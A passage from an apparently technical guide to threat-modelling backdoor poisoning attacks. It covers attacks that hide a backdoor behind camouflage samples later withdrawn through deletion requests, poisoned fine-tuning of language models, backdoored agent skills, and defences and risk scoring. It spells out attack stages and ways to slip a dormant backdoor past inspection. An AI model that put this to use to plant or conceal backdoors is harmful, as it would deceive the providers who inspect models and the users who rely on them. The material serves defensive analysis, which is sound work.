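Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of the correction. In the earlier one-weight model, the weight is 0.5 and the sample's gradient was −8. If the replacement's gradient is −2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × (−2 + 8) = 0.44. The correction lowers the weight, which training on the sample had raised. The correction requires only the model and the samples to be deleted, so it suits a provider that discards its training data.

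Second-order methods replace η with the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how each weight's gradient changes as the weights change. This should make the correction more accurate, but computing the Hessian usually requires the rest of the training data.

### The attack in four stages

Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, designed such an attack for hosted services and claim that any legitimate user could carry it out. It has four stages:

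1. The attacker submits backdoor samples and camouflage samples. He needs to control some training data and, in the simplest version, its labels.
2. The provider trains the model and inspects it. The backdoor is dormant, so the inspection has little to find.
3. The attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage but leaves the backdoor samples in place. He has to be able to choose which of his samples to withdraw, and the provider has to remove their influence from the model.
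4. He gets a triggered input to the model, as with any other backdoor.

Deletion lets the attacker get the model past an inspection and choose when to activate the backdoor afterwards. It doesn't make the backdoor stronger, because a model retrained without the camouflage samples is a model trained on clean data and backdoor samples. If a provider trains once and never checks for backdoors, an ordinary backdoor would work just as well for the attacker.

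### Shaping camouflage with influence functions

The driver's simple camouflage might not hide the backdoor well enough. Huang and colleagues improve it with influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one training sample would affect the trained model's loss on another sample. For a camouflage sample z and a backdoor sample z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = −∇θℓ(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇x∇θℓ(z)

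The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor describes how the camouflage sample's parameter gradient changes when its pixels change. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the trained weights, and the first factor converts that into a change in the loss on the backdoor sample.

With one weight and one pixel, suppose the last factor is 2, the Hessian is 4 and the loss on the backdoor sample has a gradient of −6. The influence is −(−6) × ¼ × 2 = 3. It is positive, so making the pixel brighter raises the loss on the backdoor sample, which means the trained model is less likely to give the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore brightens the pixel. (The size of the effect also depends on how many training samples there are, but the method uses only the sign.)

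The attacker makes the camouflage images from clean images outside the target class, which he chooses without the influence function. He adds the trigger and keeps the correct labels. He then changes each image in 40 small steps, moving no colour value by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, retrains his surrogate model and repeats the whole process eight times.

The attacker does all of this on the surrogate, so they never need the hosted model's gradients. Huang and colleagues adapted a public image model with 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, though a driver wouldn't have that kind of access. The theory behind influence functions doesn't strictly apply to deep networks, but Huang and colleagues argue the estimates are still a useful guide.

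### What the attack achieved

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger worked on 21.94 per cent of test images while the 200 camouflage samples were in the training set. After full retraining without them, it worked on every test image. Clean accuracy was 93.26 per cent before the deletion and 93.48 per cent after it. Huang and colleagues write that the attack used 400 backdoor samples, but their tables list 600, or 1.2 per cent of the training set.

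The table shows the results for the same trigger with four ways of unlearning.

| Unlearning method | What the provider must keep | Attack success, before → after deletion | Clean accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All remaining training data | 21.94% → 100% | 93.48% |
| SISA with three shards | All remaining data and saved sub-models | 12.26% → 99.98% | 90.65% |
| PUMA (approximate) | The model and all remaining data | 21.94% → 80.44% | 89.50% |
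| First-order correction | The model and the samples to delete | 21.94% → 83.60% | 90.53% |

The exact methods, which protect privacy best, also worked best for the attacker. The backdoor was partly active before deletion, when one triggered image in five got the attacker's answer. More camouflage can lower this rate. With 200 backdoor samples and 1,000 camouflage samples, it was 2.34 per cent.

To get these figures, the attacker also had to choose his labels, so "any legitimate user" is too broad. Huang and colleagues also tested two triggers that work with correct labels. After full retraining, one reached a success rate of 89.59 per cent with the same numbers of samples, and the other reached 91.81 per cent but took 3,000 backdoor samples. The second trigger failed on traffic signs, where its success rate after deletion was about 5 per cent.

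Deletion can also strengthen a backdoor that is fading. Huang and colleagues trained a model in rounds of 20 epochs (passes through the data) and let the attacker contribute to only two rounds. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 per cent about one round after the poisoning stopped. The camouflaged backdoor faded in the same way, but deleting the camouflage at that point raised its success rate to between 70 and 80 per cent, and the rate stayed above 50 per cent for about four rounds. The attacker can withdraw each sample only once, so he has to time the request well.

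### What the attacker loses without gradients

The idea of withdrawing camouflage came from *Hidden Poison*, in which Di, Douglas and colleagues assumed an attacker with much more access. He knows the model's architecture and can obtain gradients from a trained model, for instance because he has the training data. As in *Witches' Brew*, he uses gradient matching with correct labels to make the model misclassify one particular image, without a trigger. In one scenario, a social media filter lets through a sensitive picture of a politician shortly before an election.

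For a very simple model, camouflage needs no gradients. Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, the model's output is f(x) and the loss is −y × f(x). For every poisoned sample, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. The two losses, −y × f(x) and y × f(x), add up to zero, so the pair has no effect on training. The driver's camouflage is a rough version of this, but in a deep network the losses of the poisoned and camouflage samples don't cancel exactly.

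*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attack can work without gradients, a surrogate model or any knowledge of other people's training data. The attacker puts a semi-transparent white square in the corner of each backdoor and camouflage sample, and makes it more visible in the camouflage samples. On CIFAR-10, with 300 backdoor samples and 100 camouflage samples, the attack success rate was 0.45 per cent before deletion and 77.66 per cent after full retraining.

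Huang and colleagues later compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, using their own version of the earlier one.

| Attack | Before deletion | After full retraining | After PUMA | After first-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, no gradients | 36.71% | 100% | 50.10% | 52.53% |
| UBA-Inf, surrogate's gradients | 21.94% | 100% | 80.44% | 83.60% |

Using the surrogate's gradients hid the backdoor better and added about 30 points after approximate unlearning, but made no difference after full retraining. The real gap may be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues reported a far lower rate before deletion with the same ratio of backdoor to camouflage samples. A threat model shouldn't rule out this attack just because the hosted model's gradients are secret, since an attacker who can choose his labels loses little without them.

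### Correct labels and the attacker's own records

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with less control. All his samples keep their correct labels, and he can withdraw only his own, whereas an earlier attack with correct labels required the provider to delete samples that the attacker hadn't submitted. He trains two networks on a surrogate that imitates both training and deletion. One produces a faint trigger for each image, and the other camouflage whose parameter gradients oppose the trigger's effect. He has to be able to upload edited files, so he can't use stickers as triggers.

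On CIFAR-10, the attacker submitted 500 backdoor samples and 1,500 camouflage samples, then withdrew 250 of the camouflage samples. After a first-order correction, the attack success rate rose from 12.67 to 87.87 per cent, compared with 54.09 per cent for a version of UBA-Inf with correct labels. But clean accuracy fell from 93.35 to 83.24 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found a comparable fall when they deleted the same number of clean samples, so the drop isn't evidence of an attack. Still, a provider that lost ten points of accuracy after deleting 250 samples would probably reject the update, and the backdoor would stay dormant.

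SISA barely reduced accuracy, and the reported attack success rate after deletion was 89.01 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that models trained with only 1,000 camouflage samples had a success rate of 21.84 per cent. Retraining without the 250 deleted samples leaves 1,250 camouflage samples, which ought to keep the backdoor mostly dormant. The deleted samples may have mattered more than the rest, but an independent replication would be worthwhile.

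### Whether hosted services meet the conditions

Huang and colleagues didn't test a live service. They cite a deletion tool for Google Analytics (a website traffic service), OpenAI's privacy request portal and a news article about Meta as evidence that companies support unlearning. These show that people can ask for their data to be deleted, but not that any of the companies changes a trained model in response. But Di and colleagues cite official guidance from 2020 and a US Federal Trade Commission precedent from 2021, which suggest that organisations may have to remove deleted data from their models as well.

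However, the attack can work even if the service doesn't advertise machine unlearning. If the courier deletes the driver's photographs from its store and retrains from scratch on the remaining data next quarter, it has carried out exact unlearning with a delay.

| What the service does after a request | Likely effect on a camouflaged backdoor |
|---|---|
| Deletes the stored samples and never retrains | It stays dormant |
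| Deletes the stored samples and keeps training the same model on new data | It fades, along with the camouflage |
| Deletes the stored samples and later retrains from scratch on the rest | It switches on at the next retraining |
| Corrects the weights | It switches on, though perhaps less reliably |
| Deletes everything the requester contributed | It disappears, unless the backdoor samples came from another account |

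A retention rule could have the same effect without a deletion request. Suppose the courier deletes photographs after 12 months. If the driver uploads his camouflage in January and his backdoor samples in June, the camouflage expires first, and any retraining from scratch over the next five months will switch the backdoor on.

A driver would normally send a deletion request to the courier, which collected his photographs, rather than to the cloud provider that ran the fine-tuning job. The courier then decides whether to retrain the model. A cloud provider's promise to delete a customer's files does little to prevent this risk, because the customer can create it by retraining.

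A reviewer should therefore ask whether a deletion changes the weights, how soon, whether people can withdraw single samples, and whether the rule covers contributors as well as account holders. A privacy policy that says only that the company deletes personal data leaves most of these questions unanswered. The courier could use a test account to train a small model on photographs, 100 of which have a blue dot and a made-up label. It could then ask the provider to delete those 100 and keep sending pictures with blue dots. If the model still gives the made-up label months later, deletions probably don't change the weights.

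### Partial deletions and batches

The attacker needs nearly all of the deletion requests to be carried out. When Huang and colleagues removed half of the camouflage and fully retrained the model, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 32.81 per cent. It rose to 70.59 per cent with 80 per cent removed and 86.92 per cent with 90 per cent removed. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which most of the increase came from the second half of the deletions.

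Processing the attacker's deletion requests together with other people's can weaken the attack if the provider uses a first-order correction. When only the 200 camouflage samples were deleted, the attack succeeded 83.60 per cent of the time. This fell to 53.50 per cent when 1,800 clean samples were deleted with them, and to 19.71 per cent with 4,800. But the largest batch also lowered clean accuracy to 84.51 per cent. Under PUMA, the attack still succeeded 67.13 per cent of the time with that batch. Larger batches don't weaken the attack under full retraining, which removes all the camouflage whatever else is in the batch.

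Deleting the camouflage samples in small batches makes the attack's success rate erratic. When Huang and colleagues deleted them 50 at a time with a first-order correction, the rate went from 21.94 per cent to 51.45, 17.15, 24.40 and finally 76.99 per cent. A provider that tested only after the second batch would have measured a lower success rate than before any deletions.

SISA's shards also make the attack harder. With nine shards, Zhang and colleagues needed 1,500 backdoor samples and 1,000 camouflage samples on CIFAR-10 to get a similar effect, but clean accuracy fell from about 87 to 78 per cent. Sharding also saves less retraining when the request is to delete camouflage samples than when it is an ordinary one. If the provider has spread 200 camouflage samples at random over five shards, it will almost certainly have to retrain all five sub-models.

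### Language models

All experiments so far used small image classifiers. Recent work on language models studies related problems, but with a different attacker or from the defender's perspective.

In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), the attacker is the party that carries out the unlearning. It secretly poisons some of the samples used to remove certain knowledge from an open-weight language model, then claims the knowledge is gone. The model passes the usual checks for forgetting, but a trigger brings the knowledge back. An ordinary user could not do this by filing a deletion request, so this risk is part of deciding whether to trust the trainer.

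Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that, in three families of language models, training a model to ignore one known trigger sometimes also suppressed backdoors with other triggers. They suggest that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of weakening any that an attacker has planted. It would be useful to know whether this also works on a backdoor that is still dormant.

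Retraining a hosted language model from scratch after each deletion is usually too expensive, so the provider would have to use an approximate method or wait until it trains its next model. But a customer can cheaply retrain a small adapter without the deleted samples. In a threat model, the attack should therefore get more weight for adapters and other small fine-tuned models than for the base model.

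### Screening deletion requests

A provider can examine the samples that someone wants to withdraw before it changes the model. Checking that they match its stored training data is sensible but doesn't detect this attack, because the camouflage samples were in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues proposed looking for samples that the current model is unsure about, since backdoor samples and camouflage teach it opposite lessons. They measure this by the Gini impurity:

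impurity = 1 − Σp²

where the p's are the probabilities that the model gives to each class. For a photograph that the model calls 98 per cent "damaged" and 2 per cent "intact", the impurity is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0004), or about 0.04. At 60 and 40 per cent, it is 0.48. On CIFAR-10, a camouflage sample scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 92 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with five shards.

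This worked less well against UBA-Inf. With a threshold that let 90 per cent of clean samples through, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 73.20 per cent after full retraining and didn't fall after PUMA.

A provider that uses SISA can also compare its sub-models. Usually, only the sub-model trained on a camouflage sample classifies it confidently, while the sub-models tend to agree on an ordinary picture. Against UBA-Inf with three shards, this check reduced the attack's success rate on traffic signs from 100 to 1.68 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 only from 99.98 to 92.09 per cent. With five shards, the rate on traffic signs was 55.40 per cent.

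Both checks also carry a legal risk, because a provider that refuses one honest request in ten may break the privacy law that requires it to offer deletion. When a request scores high, the provider could grant it and test the updated model more carefully.

It may be simpler to treat each contributor's samples as a unit. When someone withdraws a few photographs, the provider can stop training on the rest of that person's photographs too. This removes the backdoor samples along with the camouflage. To get around this, the driver would need an accomplice with a separate account, and account quotas would limit what each of them could submit.

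### Testing the model again after deletion

A provider that inspects a model before its first release learns little about the model it will have after a deletion. Huang and colleagues tried three scanners, which look for signs of a hidden trigger in a finished model, and none flagged the dormant backdoor. After the deletion, one scanner found the simple patch trigger with every unlearning method tested, and the other two found it only after full retraining. None found a more advanced trigger, Narcissus.

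The timing of repairs also matters. Fine-tuning, pruning and a related method lowered the dormant backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5–15 per cent, but a later deletion by approximate unlearning raised it to 71–88 per cent. When Huang and colleagues applied the same repairs after the deletion, the rate fell to 12 per cent or less, except with Narcissus as the trigger, when it stayed at 51–90 per cent.

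Both research teams warn that scanning after every deletion request would take too much computing time. A provider could instead collect requests, update the model on a schedule and test each new version once before release. It should keep the old version running until the new one passes, if legal deadlines for deletion allow.

The provider could do a test that takes less work by running the withdrawn samples through the updated model before erasing them for good. This should work for the simpler attacks, whose camouflage samples contain the trigger and have correct labels. If 200 people had each withdrawn an honest picture, a model with 93.5 per cent accuracy would get about 13 of them wrong, with the errors spread over several classes. If the 200 pictures were camouflage for a backdoor that now works, the model would put nearly all of them in the same wrong class. The test could miss Zhao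 and colleagues' attack, because their camouflage contains a second pattern that may hide the trigger from the model.

If the provider finds a backdoor, it has to remove all the backdoor samples, not only the ones it recognises. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) points out that if the model is retrained without the identified samples, the undiscovered ones restore the trigger. In the paper's tests, full retraining removed 40.68 per cent of the poison's effect, compared with 93.72 per cent for a method that corrects the weights directly. Camouflage makes a careless clean-up more dangerous, because deleting the wrong samples could switch the backdoor on. The courier could do this if it noticed the stickers and deleted the suspicious photographs marked "damaged" but missed some of those marked "intact".

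The provider also needs to test the repaired model for more than the original trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that a repaired language model may still respond weakly to the old trigger or begin to respond to a different one, and that clean accuracy and the original attack success rate don't reveal this. Its method compares the model's answers and internal calculations for the same text with and without a trigger. The courier could similarly photograph the same parcel plain, with an orange sticker, with a blue sticker and with a strip of tape, and check that the model's answer stays the same.

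## Combine the assumptions and rule attacks in or out

Camouflage samples threaten only services that accept deletion requests, and most other attacks also depend on some feature of the service. The table lists what each family of attacks requires. An attack is possible only if one person, or a group working together, has everything in its row. A "plain" trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase, is one the attacker picks without computing anything.

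| Attack family | Training samples | Label control | Parameter gradients | Weight or code control | Trigger delivery | Deletion requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled samples | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correctly labelled samples, plain trigger | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Computed trigger (Narcissus, ShadowPrint) | Yes | Sometimes | No, but a surrogate's input gradients | No | Yes | No |
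| Gradient matching | Yes | No | A surrogate's are enough | No | Yes | No |
| Camouflage, chosen labels | Yes | Yes | Helpful but not necessary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camouflage, correct labels | Yes | No | A surrogate's are enough | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious loss code | No | No | The victim's program computes them | Loss code | Yes | No |
| Dishonest trainer or edited weights | No | No | No | Weights | Yes | No |
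| Altered architecture | No | No | No | Model structure | Yes | No |
| Malicious federated updates | No | No | The shared model's | Updates | Yes | No |
| Reseller's hidden instructions | No | No | No | No, only the prompt | Yes | No |

### What each column removes

If outsiders can't get samples into the training set, the first six rows no longer apply. The other five are attacks by suppliers, insiders or partners. Taking away label control rules out only two rows, because the attacker can switch to correctly labelled samples. Refusing deletion requests also rules out two, but the same attacker could still plant an ordinary backdoor. Protecting weights and code rules out four rows but doesn't stop contributors.

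Gradients matter less than the amount of research on them suggests. If no attacker could compute a parameter gradient of any model, gradient matching, camouflage with correct labels and federated attacks would be ruled out, but the attacks in the other eight rows would still work. In practice, keeping the weights secret doesn't rule out even the first three, because attackers can compute gradients on surrogate models and federated clients receive the shared model.

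Every attack in the table needs a trigger to reach the model, so blocking all triggers would stop them all. But ordinary users can supply a trigger, such as a retailer's logo, without knowing it, and a reviewer has to consider this before crossing out this column.

Ruling out several kinds of access quickly narrows the list of possible attacks. For example, suppose a courier driver's photographs go straight from the firm's app to a clerk who labels them. The driver can't control the labels, weights or code. He also can't edit pixels, which rules out gradient matching and most computed triggers. If the firm doesn't delete single photographs on request, he can only use correctly labelled samples with a plain trigger.

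### A marketplace that trains on its users' uploads

Suppose a second-hand marketplace uses an image classifier to flag prohibited goods. Every month it trains a new model from scratch on 50,000 photographs that sellers have uploaded, using the category each seller chose as the label. No account may have more than 20 photographs in the training set, and sellers can have any photograph deleted.

The credible attacker is a seller with a reason to get past the filter, such as an ivory dealer. He photographs ivory carvings next to a blue card and lists them as plastic ornaments. Later he puts the same card in the listings he wants to protect, so he controls both the poisoned samples and the inputs that carry the trigger. He needs 30 accounts to submit 600 samples, or 1.2 per cent of the set. A camouflaged version like UBA-Inf requires 40 accounts, because he must also submit 200 samples to withdraw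 later.

All six contributor rows apply here. Gradient matching and computed triggers apply because the marketplace accepts edited files. The camouflage attacks deserve less attention unless the marketplace inspects each model before release, because without that inspection the dealer has no reason to hide the backdoor at first.

The cheapest control is probably to train only on photographs from sellers who have already received a payment into a verified bank account, which the marketplace can check from information it already has. If an unverified account costs 50 cents and a verified one costs $50, the price of 30 accounts rises from $15 to $1,500, which an ivory dealer might still pay. Staff could also recheck the labels on a random 2 per cent of photographs, or 1,000 a month. At five seconds each, this would take about 83 minutes, and the sample would contain about 12 of the dealer's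 600 photographs.

Removing everything an account uploaded when it withdraws a photograph would help less here than at the courier firm. The upload limit forces the dealer to use many accounts, so he can confine the camouflage to ten of them and withdraw only those. The marketplace would do better to test the updated model on the withdrawn photographs.

Statistical detection is another option. *SCR* (2026) considers a similar attacker, who can change contributed images and, where necessary, their labels, but can't influence training. Its defence assumes the defender has a small set of labelled images known to be clean. The marketplace should have its own staff take these images, because a sample of old uploads could include some from the dealer.

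The marketplace can poison a private copy of its data with a harmless trigger to test whether 20 photographs, one account's worth, are enough to plant a backdoor. If they are, an attacker needs only one account, so the marketplace can't rely on the price of 30 accounts as a deterrent and needs better checks on the photographs themselves.

### A company with one outside contractor

Suppose an accounting software company fine-tunes a hosted language model on 10,000 examples of customers' questions and good answers, and one contractor wrote 200 of them, or 2 per cent. In Souly and colleagues' tests on a hosted model, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, fewer than this contractor wrote, were enough to teach the model a simple behaviour.

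The contractor writes both the questions and the answers, so he has label control. He could teach the model to recommend a friend's tax service whenever someone asks about overseas payroll. Customers already ask about that, so he needs no account and never has to send a trigger himself. He could limit himself to correctly labelled examples, but he has little reason to. Gradient matching is less of a concern because the examples are text, and he can't use camouflage if the contract gives him no right to withdraw the examples he sold.

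Choosing which examples to poison, instead of picking them at random, would not cost an attacker much. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies how to do this and puts the computing needed at about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, or $152 at an assumed $2 an hour. According to the paper, defences tested only against randomly chosen poison can look much better than they are.

The base model, which the contractor didn't make, could also contain a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats these as separate threats. One attacker supplies poisoned examples, while another releases a base model whose backdoor may survive fine-tuning on clean data. The company should also treat them separately, because checking the contractor's work won't reveal anything about the base model.

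The easiest control is to have a second person read all 200 examples together, which takes three hours and 20 minutes at a minute each. An unexplained recommendation that appears 60 times is much easier to spot in one supplier's work than in a random sample of the whole set. The reader might miss a subtler behaviour. The company could also fine-tune a second model without the contractor's examples, put his 200 questions to both models, and read the answers that differ, which would require one additional training job.

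The company can also test the assumption that 200 examples are enough. It could write 200 harmless examples that teach the model to end its answer with a fixed phrase when a question mentions a certain word, then train with its usual settings. If the model almost never added the phrase to answers to such questions, the contractor would be a lesser threat than this analysis assumes. A single trial wouldn't rule him out, though, because models learn some triggers and behaviours more easily than others.

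### An assistant that reads outside mail

The third service is a hosted assistant that summarises incoming mail and drafts replies. Anyone can send it mail, but the model is not trained on the messages.

A stranger can therefore deliver a trigger but cannot plant the backdoor it would activate. This rules out all the contributor rows, although the stranger can still attempt prompt injection. A complete backdoor attack needs a supplier, meaning whoever trained the model, changed its architecture, wrote a training library or added hidden instructions. That supplier could send the triggering mail himself, as in the attack that Wei and colleagues studied, or have an accomplice send it. For most companies, prompt injection by a stranger is a more credible threat than a backdoor attack by a supplier.

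The company can limit both attacks by requiring a person to approve any reply, payment or file transfer that follows from outside mail. The company doesn't need to know whether the bad instruction came from the message or from the model's training. Approval takes staff time, and people who approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them.

The assumption "never trains on it" needs continued checking. *Malice in Agentland* includes a third attacker, who can't touch the training examples directly but can alter the environment in which a developer collects them. The developer runs a strong model in that environment, records what it does, and trains another model on the recordings. If the assistant's provider saved successful sessions to improve the next version, a stranger's mail would enter training the same way, and the contributor rows would apply again.

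A new add-on could also change the result. *BadSkill* (2026) describes an attack that puts a small backdoored model inside a third-party "skill", a package that gives an agent a new ability. The attacker acts only while developing the skill and can't change the agent's main language model, core software or permissions on the computer. A review that covered only the main model would miss this attacker, so the company should repeat the analysis whenever it installs a skill that contains a model.

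### Common errors

A rule that limits each contributor to 1 per cent of the data allows 500 samples at the marketplace and 100 at the software company. Both may be enough for a backdoor. Earlier proofs required the attacker to control a constant fraction of the training set, which supported stating limits as percentages. But *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single sample can be enough to backdoor these models, even if the attacker doesn't know the other samples. One sample is 0.01 per cent of 10,000 and 0.0001 per cent of a million. This result is a good reason to state limits as counts, although the proof leaves out stealth and so doesn't show that such a sample would get past a filter.

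Another mistake is to end the analysis once the attacker has planted the backdoor. If the software company's contractor had chosen a meaningless code word as his trigger and had no way to send it to the assistant, the backdoor would go unused. With the mail assistant, a reviewer may make the opposite mistake and forget to ask who could have planted a backdoor, because strangers can so easily send it triggers.

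Readers also confuse the access used in a test with the access an attacker has. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that follows gradients to find promising changes to a file, then tries many candidates. According to its appendix, a real attacker might work without gradients, which the paper simulates with a similar search that picks changes at random. The gradient-based test shows how badly the detector can fail under an efficient search, but it doesn't show that outsiders have the gradients, so its success rate is unsuitable as a forecast in a risk register.

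The last common error is to give one attacker the powers of two people. Feng and colleagues define an attacker who can poison the training pipeline, and cite large-scale data collection, MLaaS supply chains and outsourced training as settings where this happens. That broad definition is reasonable for a paper about an attack that might work in all three. But an outsourced trainer can relabel other people's images, and someone who posts pictures on the web usually can't. A reviewer who uses the paper has to choose one setting and check that an attacker in that setting can do everything the experiment required.

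*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats an outside contributor and a malicious model builder as separate attackers. The contributor has to avoid alerting the model's builder, so the paper tests that attack at low poisoning ratios, such as 5 per cent or less. A malicious builder can poison any share of the training set, including all of it. A defence that works against a contributor's few poisoned samples may therefore fail against a malicious builder. A threat model that combines two people's powers should state that they are colluding and explain why they would.

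### Scoring what remains

The table only rules attacks in or out, so a team with six possible attacks and time to deal with two also needs a way to rank them. Bitton and colleagues had security experts rank the attributes of attacks to produce severity scores. *FRAME* automates more of the work and adds details of the particular system.

The system's owner picks one type of attacker and fills in a questionnaire. The answers become scores from 0 to 1 for 18 factors, such as how easily this attacker could alter training data or labels. *FRAME* knows which factors each attack depends on and multiplies their scores:

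feasibility = score of factor 1 × score of factor 2 × …

Suppose an adversarial example depends on three factors and a backdoor on six, and the owner scores each factor 0.8. The product is 0.8³ = 0.51 for the adversarial example and 0.8⁶ = 0.26 for the backdoor. *FRAME* then takes logarithms, which narrows the gap between high and low products, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. If the lowest product on the list is 0.01 and the highest is 0.51, the backdoor gets 0.83.

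The next step is to multiply by the attack's success rate in published experiments, giving preference to those that resemble the system under review. With a success rate of 95 per cent, the backdoor's likelihood is 0.83 × 0.95 = 0.79. *FRAME* calculates this separately for triggers that arrive digitally and physically, then combines them:

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital) × (1 − physical)

With a physical likelihood of 0.2, the overall likelihood is 1 − 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.83. Multiplying by an impact of 0.6 and then by 10 gives a final risk score of about 5 out of 10.

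Filling in the questionnaire for one attacker at a time is a good way to avoid crediting an attacker with another attacker's capabilities. *FRAME* also sets a score to zero in special cases where the attacker lacks something essential, which has the same effect as crossing out a row. For example, an attack that needs confidence scores is impossible if the service returns only decisions.

The scores are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Multiplying the factors treats them as independent requirements, although one stolen password might meet several of them. It also tends to rank backdoors lower, because they need access both before and after training. If the rescaling uses only the attacks on one system, the top attack gets a feasibility of 1 even when it is hard to carry out, so you can't compare scores between systems.

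None of the 18 factors covers deletion requests, the number of samples an attacker can place, or the cost of accounts. The marketplace's owner would have to reflect the 20-photograph limit, the bank check and the dealer's 30 accounts in one answer about how easy it is to alter the training data, and two owners could easily choose different answers.

*FRAME*'s formulas also have problems. The printed formula for impact multiplies together (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so worse harm produces a lower score, although the accompanying text says it should produce a higher one. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this. To account for a defence, *FRAME* multiplies the old risk score by the attack's success rate against the defended model, but the old score already includes a success rate. If a defence cuts success from 80 to 30 per cent, the risk should fall to 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent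 of its old value. *FRAME*'s method gives 30 per cent, which overstates the defence's benefit.

The evaluation of *FRAME* covered six real systems. Three experts rated the overall accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average, and the systems' owners generally agreed with the top threats. However, both groups had already seen the results, which may have influenced their opinions. Nobody compared the scores with later attacks. The success rates come from a database that a language model extracted from papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

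For the three invented services, it would make sense to cross out the rows for impossible attacks first and score only the rest. The difference between 5.0 and 4.8 is too small to base a decision on. If changing one uncertain answer reverses the order of two attacks, the owner should investigate that answer before spending money on defending against either.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about how much access a threat model should grant. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that abundant real-world evidence shows attackers using simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders don't have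 such a system's gradients and normally can't query it. Attackers also can't change the features of network traffic freely, because those features constrain one another.

Grosse and colleagues' survey shows how much the assumption about model access matters. Only 4.1 per cent of respondents' projects gave third parties the access needed for white-box adversarial examples, compared with 34.6 per cent when the attacker didn't need the model.

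The best argument on this side is about cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), compare an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. If every error costs the same and training costs nothing extra, hardening pays only when

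z < A × p

If the model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the company can accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues add that hardened training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and recommend that most companies look first at the design of the system around the model.

The formula concerns adversarial examples, but it can give a rough answer for backdoors if p is the share of inputs with a trigger. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's CIFAR-10 test, safer training settings lowered accuracy from 89.3 to 86.5 per cent. If the marketplace lost as much accuracy and the settings stopped the backdoor completely, hardening would be worthwhile once about 3.1 per cent of uploads contained the trigger, or roughly 1,570 out of 50,000 a month. One ivory dealer is likely to list far fewer.

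Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors caused by attackers may do much more harm than ordinary ones. If letting through one of the dealer's listings did 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to 0.16 per cent, or about 80 uploads a month. The answer therefore depends heavily on the harm, which the marketplace has to estimate for itself.

The opposing view starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, a 19th-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply it to machine learning by telling researchers to assume the attacker knows the defence completely. A defence that survives this attacker will also survive one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that the attacker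 should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

Strong attackers also help measure how well a defence works. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the fault, but someone searching deliberately might find it quickly. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the most common approach in robustness research because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

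Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against an attacker who knows the defence, and that they tested over 73 per cent of defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small and fairly easy datasets. When Abad and colleagues retested selected defences under harder conditions, the defences performed substantially worse.

Access to a hosted model can also widen. A provider may start training on customers' ratings, publish its base model, or let customers run single training steps. Someone who copied the weights last year still has them after the company fixes its permissions. Even Grosse and colleagues, who think research is too generous to attackers, advise against relying on settings a company can easily change.

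The two sides are partly answering different questions. Apruzzese and colleagues and Raff and colleagues want to know which risks a company should spend money on, while Carlini and colleagues want to know whether a defence works. Carlini and colleagues don't ask evaluations to assume an all-powerful attacker, since no defence could withstand someone who can change anything. They say that an evaluation should fit its purpose. A spam filter facing outsiders needs a different test from the vision system of a self-driving car.

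For a hosted service, the safest compromise is to assume that the attacker knows a lot but can change little. Knowledge leaks without a trace and the company can't take it back, but it can list, log and revoke write access. The marketplace should assume that the ivory dealer knows its model design, upload limit and detection method, but not that he can edit the model file, unless a review of permissions shows that he could.

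Carlini and colleagues still accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. If staff recheck a new random selection of photographs each month, that selection meets both conditions. The identity of the base model fails the first, because changing the model would mean rebuilding the service.

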